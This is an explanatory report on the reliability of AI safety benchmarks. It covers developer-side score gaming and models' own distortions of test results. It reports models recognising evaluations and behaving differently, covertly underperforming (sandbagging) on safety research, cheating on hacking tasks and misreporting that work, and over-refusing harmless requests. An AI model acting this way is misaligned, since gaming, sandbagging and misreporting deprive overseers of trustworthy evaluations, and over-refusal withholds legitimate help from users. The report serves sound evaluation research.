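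Finally, 68% of the benchmarks use only one prompt and one reply. They can't detect a model that refuses at first and gives in after ten more messages, or one that behaves well in conversation but deletes the wrong files during a long task. Some of developers' own tests go beyond single exchanges, such as the thousands of simulated coding tasks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. But HELM Safety still consists mostly of short prompts. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative trends, so a difference of a few percentage points shouldn't matter.

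In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks of all kinds, drawn from leading conferences up to 2024. About 8% of the papers were on alignment. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Contested definitions were common in alignment, where benchmarks are meant to measure qualities like "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

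More than a quarter of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on easily available questions. They illustrate the risk with an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. A safety benchmark assembled from old, widely shared attack prompts could have the same weakness. The review's own classifications have limited reliability, since reviewers who independently classified the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

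### What an imperfect benchmark can still do

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Even Yu and colleagues, who are among their harsher critics, accept that benchmarks can reveal vulnerabilities. If a model answers a request for help with a chemical weapon, its developer has something to fix, whether or not "harmful refusal" exists as a single attribute. Failures are easier to interpret than passes because one bad answer proves that the model can give bad answers, while a good answer proves very little about how it will respond to the next request.

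A saturated test can also serve as a coarse filter. Ulurmak and Kurban make this point about benchmarks in general, and it seems especially apt for tests that use blatantly harmful requests. SimpleSafetyTests can't rank the models that pass nearly all of it, but a new model that failed a third of it would stand out.

Benchmarks can also rank models for a narrow purpose. A company that wants a customer-service assistant to resist requests for harassing messages can compare models on HarmBench's 25 harassment questions, although it should ignore small differences because there are so few questions. Stewart and colleagues recommend reading results this way, with each behaviour considered separately. They add that even the combined score may be good enough for some purposes, as long as nobody takes it to show that one model is safer in a particular respect.

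The best defence of a combined score is that it doesn't have to measure a single attribute. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. The signs needn't rise and fall together, and the total is useful because each of them matters. A safety score could work the same way, but its developers would have to justify its components and weights. HarmBench has 100 questions about copyright and 56 about chemical and biological harm, and it counts every question equally, so reciting copyrighted text affects a model's score nearly twice as much as helping with chemical and biological weapons.

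## How can a developer raise a safety score without making the system safer?

HarmBench's mix of questions gives developers one easy way to raise a model's score without making it safer. Suppose a model reproduces 80 of the 100 copyrighted texts, and its developer adds a filter that blocks all of them. The model's score on the 398 usable questions rises by 20 percentage points, although it is as likely as before to help with a chemical weapon. The score rises by the same amount whether the developer added the filter to improve it or to avoid a lawsuit from publishers.

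There appears to be no publicly proven case of a developer deliberately gaming a safety evaluation. The best-documented disputes are about general leaderboards and tests of ability. For safety tests, most of the evidence comes from experiments showing that a method of gaming would work, or from honest choices that could have had the same effect as gaming. Developers have incentives to game safety tests, but that isn't evidence that any of them did.

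### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can raise scores on six maths and science benchmarks. A small model averaged 42.5% when trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and 53.3% when trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. Training it on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave 61.2%, so contamination produced more than half the gain from the larger dataset with about one-ninetieth of the data.

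A refusal benchmark should be even easier to memorise, because the right response to nearly every question is to refuse. But cheating is harder to define, since teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is a normal part of safety training. The score is misleading if the model has learned to refuse the benchmark's requests but not others like them.

A developer can raise a safety score by accident if test requests end up in the training data. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a more psychologically informed way and tested it on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Of the benchmark's 440 basic requests, 37 were also in the model's training data, because both collections drew on the same public datasets. The researchers removed these requests before testing. Otherwise, memorisation could have changed the score on the basic requests by up to eight points.

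Training data can overlap with a safety test in ways that a check for exact copies would miss. *HARC* (2026), a paper on making refusals more robust, reports that one of its training sets shared topics, but no exact prompts, with its attack tests. Training on material similar to a test can raise the score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They trained a model on different mixes of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to those in Arena. As the share of Arena data in the mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited. A safety team might get a similar boost by writing training examples in the style of a well-known benchmark.

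### Refusing more of everything

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful ones. For this reason, according to *PsychoSafe*, SORRY-Bench recommends pairing its benchmark with a test of harmless requests.

HELM Safety includes a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, XSTest, but averages it with four others. Suppose a model gets 95% on BBQ's multiple-choice questions and refuses everything else. It would get full marks on the other three datasets. On XSTest, where 200 of the 450 requests are harmful, it would get about 0.44 if refusing the harmless ones earned nothing. Its overall score would be about 0.88, higher than DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 in the results for late 2025, even though hardly anyone could use the model.

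In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 publicly downloadable models on both kinds of request. Many of the models are small and now old. The table shows some of the results on the OR-Bench benchmark.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
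| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon has the best result in the last column, but Qwen is almost as good on harmful requests and refuses about one-twelfth as many harmless ones. Frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, since Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which used newly generated prompts, likewise found a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

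The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. Several of Al Hasan and Biswas's models gave almost no unsafe answers, which leaves little variation to correlate, and a weak model like Airavata can do badly on both measures. With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

Over-refusal can also harm the people that refusals are supposed to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When someone wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, the older Llama-3-8B declined to reply because its answer might seem discriminatory.

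### Changing only how a reply begins

A language model writes a reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. A reply that starts with an apology and "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal. Training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the opening words. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues called this "shallow safety alignment" and found that safety training mainly affected the first few words of a reply in the models they studied.

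A model can do very well on short, plainly worded harmful requests because it nearly always starts with a refusal. It may still give a harmful answer if an attacker finds a way past that opening. The developer needn't have intended this, since training that simply rewards refusals could produce the same result.

It isn't clear how often safety training changes a model's output more than its internal workings. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies on evaluation and safety, treat this as a hypothesis about particular models that research hasn't settled. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further training can make a model less safe and its evaluation results less consistent. One would expect this if the original safety training was superficial, but there could be other reasons.

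*HARC* tries to make refusals more robust by linking them to the model's internal representation of harmfulness. On a Llama model, it improved resistance to four kinds of attack, and the improvement held across three training runs with different random seeds. This suggests that ordinary safety training leaves room for improvement that a plain refusal score may not show.

### Publishing the best of several versions

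When a developer runs many versions of a model through a noisy test, the top scorer usually looks better than it is. The best-documented case of developers testing many versions in private is Chatbot Arena. It ranks models by how much people like their replies, not by safety, so the case shows how the method works but not whether anyone has used it on a safety score.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private model versions that Meta tested on the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they didn't release.

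Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could add to a score. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the practice, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in their summary of the findings, but about 50 points from testing 20 in their detailed account.

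LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, as far as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the paper assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as people voted on the released model. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary statistical noise.

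That last point doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the best score is exploiting noise. But the operators are probably right that luck adds far less than 100 points. The copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average. New votes correct this error over time, but a fixed safety benchmark collects no new data, so a lucky score stays in the system card unless someone reruns the test with new questions.

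Meta's entry also differed from the model Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental".

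The closest thing to an admission of manipulation is a secondhand report about benchmarks that were not safety evaluations. According to remio, a software vendor's site, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI science, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks, but stressed that he had not led that team. Meta's head of generative AI had earlier denied a separate accusation, also unrelated to safety evaluations, that the company trained on test questions.

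### Choosing what to report

A developer can give a misleading impression with accurate results. Yu and colleagues list how often Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused four kinds of harmful request, and how common each kind was in a large collection of real conversations:

| Kind of request | Refused | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% |
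| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% |

The plain average of the four rates is 90%. Weighting them by how common each type of request is gives 85%, because requests for sexual content greatly outnumber the others. A developer who reported only the self-harm result could claim 98%. There might be good reasons to use any of these figures (self-harm, for example, is rare but can be fatal), but readers need to know which one the developer chose.

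Developers can run several safety tests and publish only the one their model happens to do well on. A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. *SSP-Bench* compared models' results on older, fixed tests with their results on its newly generated prompts. The correlation was 0.68 for one older test, WildGuard, but −0.06 for another, LlamaGuard-1.

Settings also affect a score. In *PsychoSafe*, adding written instructions made the original model comply with fewer harmful requests, without any training. A developer could honestly report a result obtained with such instructions, but customers who write their own instructions couldn't tell from it what to expect. It can be hard to tell whether a change in settings is gaming. In a blog post, Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran a well-known coding benchmark on OpenAI's model o1 and got much lower scores than the company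 had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the test by changing how it was run, but concedes that the changes could perhaps be justified.

A developer could also raise its score without changing any replies, by trying several graders and keeping the most lenient. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models from different families judge every reply. The models' judgements matched closely on refusals of harmless requests but differed substantially on which replies were harmful, and most headline safety scores depend on judgements of harm.

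Common rules would limit this freedom, but Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models. Companies differ in which attacks they test, how many attempts they allow, who judges the replies and what they publish. So if a system card leaves out a test, outsiders can't assume the developer is hiding a bad result, because it may never have run the test.

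### Testing dangerous capabilities too lightly

On a dangerous-capability test, a developer has a reason to want a low score, because a high one may mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The developer can get a low score through weak elicitation, without altering any data. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. If an evaluator gives the model one try at each of many such tasks, the model will succeed at about 10% of them. If the evaluator gives it ten independent tries at each and counts the best, it will succeed at about 65%. With a warning threshold of 50%, the model would fall below the threshold in the first case and exceed it in the second.

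Developers can test too lightly without meaning to. Anthropic's update log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). According to the review, some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps. Nothing in the review suggests that this was deliberate, and a company trying to hide weak testing would probably not have published it.

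The same review shows a tradeoff between thorough and frequent testing. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This should make each test more reliable, but it also gives a model's abilities more time to grow between tests.

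### Moving the threshold

A developer can also keep the score the same and change the limit it has to stay below. The main evidence for and against this comes from Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require. It implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which is substantially different.

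*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause and raised the next threshold for models that do AI research. A model used to cross that threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It now has to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one, a standard the old policy had used for a higher threshold.

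The timing invites suspicion because, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" of this kind, but it no longer commits Anthropic to making one by itself.

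Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting its policy as version 3.0. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

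Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy created bad incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This serious argument resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weaker rewards when important work is hard to measure. With less at stake, Anthropic might judge its models more honestly, but it could also more easily go ahead with a dangerous one.

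Williams and Freund make that objection themselves. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also complain that Anthropic still largely grades its own work. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors didn't take similar precautions. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to commitments the company wouldn't keep. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and says Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he too thinks it better to do this openly than to change the policy quietly just before a release.

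Anthropic's rewrite of the threshold made it easier to report that a model "does not cross the AI research threshold", because a model can now meet a weaker standard of safety than the old policy required. This isn't proven gaming, since Anthropic published the new threshold and explained its reasons, and there is no evidence that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old one.

Smaller revisions can have a similar effect. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, in what it called a minor revision. In April 2026, it specified that the AI research threshold meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Readers had found the earlier wording unclear, and Anthropic said the substance hadn't changed significantly. The next month, it revised the threshold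 for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year. Williams and Freund welcome frequent revision because a policy written for older models may not suit newer ones. But it also means that the same threshold name can have different definitions in two system cards, so readers who compare them need to check which version of the policy each one used.

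## What if the model recognises the test or cheats on it?

Even when a developer tests a model honestly and thoroughly, the model's own behaviour can distort the result in three ways. These don't all push the result in the same direction.

| What the model does | Tests where it matters most | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test and behaves better because of it | Propensity tests | The model looks safer than it is |
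| Underperforms on purpose (sandbagging) | Dangerous-capability tests | The model looks less capable, and therefore safer, than it is |
| Reaches a high score by a forbidden shortcut (cheating) | Ability and dangerous-capability tests | The model looks more capable than it is |

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model respects privacy and how well it can hack. A model that recognises the privacy test might leave a customer's files alone there but read them in real use. On the hacking test, a sandbagging model would deliberately fail tasks it could complete. A cheating model would get credit for finding the answer without breaking in, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

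### How can researchers tell that a model has recognised a test?

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it mentions being tested, either in its reply or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before and between actions. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier Claude models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The model may have noticed more tests by the end, or it may have become more likely to mention noticing them.

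*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a study in which Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 scored 60%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

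Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. It can also overcount, because models sometimes say they are being tested when they aren't. In a study of six OpenAI models, the models said this in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who put this question to nine models using 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.95 on transcripts where an AI agent used tools. In ordinary chats the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and people scored 0.81.

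All the models answered "test" too often, and the question itself sometimes gave them a clue. Direct questions therefore show what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it recognises during a task. A model could also give a false answer.

A third method looks for patterns of activity inside the model that accompany ideas such as "this is fake". Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading these patterns reviewed each transcript from an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

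Under this scoring rule, a transcript can score low even if the model recognised the test, as long as recognition didn't visibly affect its behaviour. Mythos 5.2 could therefore have recognised more than 43% of the tests. The method also depends on finding the right internal patterns and interpreting them correctly. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the published safety results.

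Anthropic accepts that its methods miss cases. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic adds that models may also understand how people monitor them better than researchers think.

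OpenAI took a similar position on December 3, 2026, in *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models is better at spotting tests. Stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem deliberate. A new generation can therefore recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. This is a clear case of proxy drift, since nobody has changed the test or tried to game it.

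### Does recognition change what the model does?

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using emails that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. It identified internal patterns related to fake or suspicious content and weakened them while the model was running. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

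This is better evidence than a correlation because Anthropic changed the patterns itself, although the change may have affected more than recognition. Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models even with recognition suppressed, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. But Anthropic could not rule out that recognition had contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

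Recognition can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

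Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly worked out that they were supposed to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This is plausible because a warning in the middle of a task can look like a prompt injection, and a model that expects an attack may ignore it.

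The researchers then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The experiment supports the researchers' explanation, but they studied only six models and matched tests with real cases only approximately.

### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

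A small experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that deliberately includes a tempting shortcut. In some runs, peralice added one line to the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
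|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected Fable 5.1 but cut Fable 5.2's rate by about four-fifths. Someone who saw only the second column of results would think Fable 5.2 almost never takes shortcuts. Even the 34% could be lower than the rate in real use, if the model recognised the honeypot in some of the runs without the line.

peralice calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days. Testing is expensive, so peralice tried only the one change that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The post's original title called the model paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

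The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that telling a model about an evaluation makes no significant difference. But peralice's line also says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. The experiments also used models from different companies, so Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to such hints.

Other tests suggest that Fable 5.2 improved less than its honeypot results imply. On a benchmark that peralice was developing with Goodhart Labs, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. When the automatic graders flagged Fable 5.2, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. After looking more closely, peralice found that the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code.

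peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as bait. It exploited them. peralice's impression is that the model lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, a developer could truthfully report a sharp fall in cheating on honeypots while customers noticed little change.

### Does recognising a test mean the model is pretending?

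A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive its testers. Anthropic doubts that Sonnet 4.5 was. It suspects that noticing a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning, much as a driver checks the mirrors more carefully with an examiner in the car.

Some tests are also so unrealistic that a capable model should notice. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 raised suspicions in "extreme or contrived" scenarios. Anthropic also wondered whether earlier Claude models had recognised that tests were fictional and "played along". If so, the tests may have made those models look worse than they were, since misbehaving in an apparent story is different from misbehaving in a real office. Anthropic expects refusals based on such suspicions to be rare in real use. It thinks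 that if a real situation seems outlandish, a model that voices its doubts is safer than one that goes along with something harmful.

Some models give well-meaning reasons for behaving strategically. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 expressed concern that dishonest shortcuts "could poison training data" and acted well. N8 Programs argues that such cases don't fit the usual picture of a model hiding malicious goals. But these are selected examples, and the reasons a model writes down may not drive its behaviour.

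A test result can be inaccurate even if the model's motive is harmless. Anthropic calls the influence of recognition problematic "even if the mechanism itself is benign". But the motive affects how bad the error could be. A model that is just more careful during tests will probably still behave acceptably in use, while one that hides its aims could behave far worse. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment fits the first possibility better, because suppressing recognition made the model behave somewhat worse but didn't reveal a completely different character.

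### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to study because a low score has many possible causes. A model may lack the ability, refuse the task or give up early, or the evaluator may have used weak elicitation.

A little sandbagging could change a headline result. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. If the model deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it could complete, it scores 45% and the developer releases it without those safeguards.

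Kumari writes that Anthropic, in its risk report, considers two kinds of reason for sandbagging. A model might hold back because it is reluctant to act dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of release or avoiding closer monitoring. People could also instruct a model to underperform, in which case the developer or whoever else gave the instruction would be gaming the evaluation. Anthropic raises these as possibilities and says they are more worrying when a model can both recognise tests and deceive.

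Goodhart Labs found a borderline case when it asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do difficult arithmetic in its head. In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also work as a calculator. Fable 5.2 hardly ever used it that way, yet HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* reports that the model stopped within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs when the calculator was available, compared with 6 of 19 when it wasn't. The model also got more answers right per run without it.

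Goodhart Labs interprets this as saving effort, not as full sandbagging. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. If the effect is real, a small detail of the test can lower a model's measured ability even when the model doesn't intend to hide it.

N8 Programs also points to a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. This seems closer to true sandbagging because the model concealed what it was doing. Tests of safety research are unusual among capability tests because people want a high score. If a model holds back on them, its developer may underestimate how much the model could help make later models safer.

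### Cheating on hacking tests

Cheating is easier to document than sandbagging because it usually leaves a record of actions. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Each task has rules about what the model may do. AISI counted a model as cheating when it broke these rules or went outside the task's scope to get a result by a shortcut. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat.

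AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, and all five attempted to cheat. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and thinks the way developers train their models matters more.

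These rates are lower bounds. AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating and checked the search against cases that people had already found, but warns that it may have missed some. Asking the models about their behaviour didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI accepts that some of this may be misunderstanding, and its definition of cheating doesn't require intent to deceive.

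The chain of thought wasn't reliable either. Models often didn't mention the step that broke the rules. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The table shows how often models tried to cheat, not how much cheating inflated AISI's published scores. AISI staff review the records by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, none of those results includes successful cheating. This review takes time, and AISI worries that faster model releases will leave outside testers too little time to do it.

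Cheating can inflate scores substantially when evaluators don't check for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for Dreadnode, a security company. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes were unearned, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Despite the study's title, one model didn't cheat under the ordinary instructions.

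Kouremetis also added warnings to the instructions. The strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still got some passes by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more often. Earlier audits of a well-known set of hacking tasks had found much less cheating. One by NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3% of records. The gap probably reflects differences in models, tasks and detection methods, so none of these rates shows how often AI cheats in general.

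### One model with three time horizons

When a model cheats, evaluators have to decide how to score the attempt, and this decision can matter more than anything else about the test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, faced it with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's best-known result is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and calculated three values:

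| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same model behaviour can produce different success rates depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model tries 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% (6 of 20) if cheating counts as failure, 70% (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success, and 50% (6 of 12) if the evaluator leaves out the cheated tasks.

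The time horizon varies even more because it depends on the task length at which success falls to 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Values of 71 or 270 hours therefore come from extending a curve far beyond the longest tasks.

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would have made Sol look like an enormous leap. The standard rule is sensible for measuring what a model achieves within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating avoids having to count them as either success or failure, but it left METR with no data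 for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

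### When a low cheating rate is good news

Several organisations now publish cheating rates as safety results in their own right. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has a benchmark called CheatBench, and Gray Swan includes a similar test in its public tracker of AI risks. Claude Opus 5.5 appears in both, as well as in peralice's work. It cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench (IT Brew, *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*), 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's test (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*) and about 30% of the time on the benchmark from Goodhart Labs.

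A model's cheating rate evidently depends on which temptations the test includes, so a figure like 4.1% means little without a description of the test. Comparisons between models may be more reliable. Grok and Gemini models had high rates on both CheatBench (78% and 75%) and Gray Swan's test (50.9% and 62.8%), although the model versions may differ.

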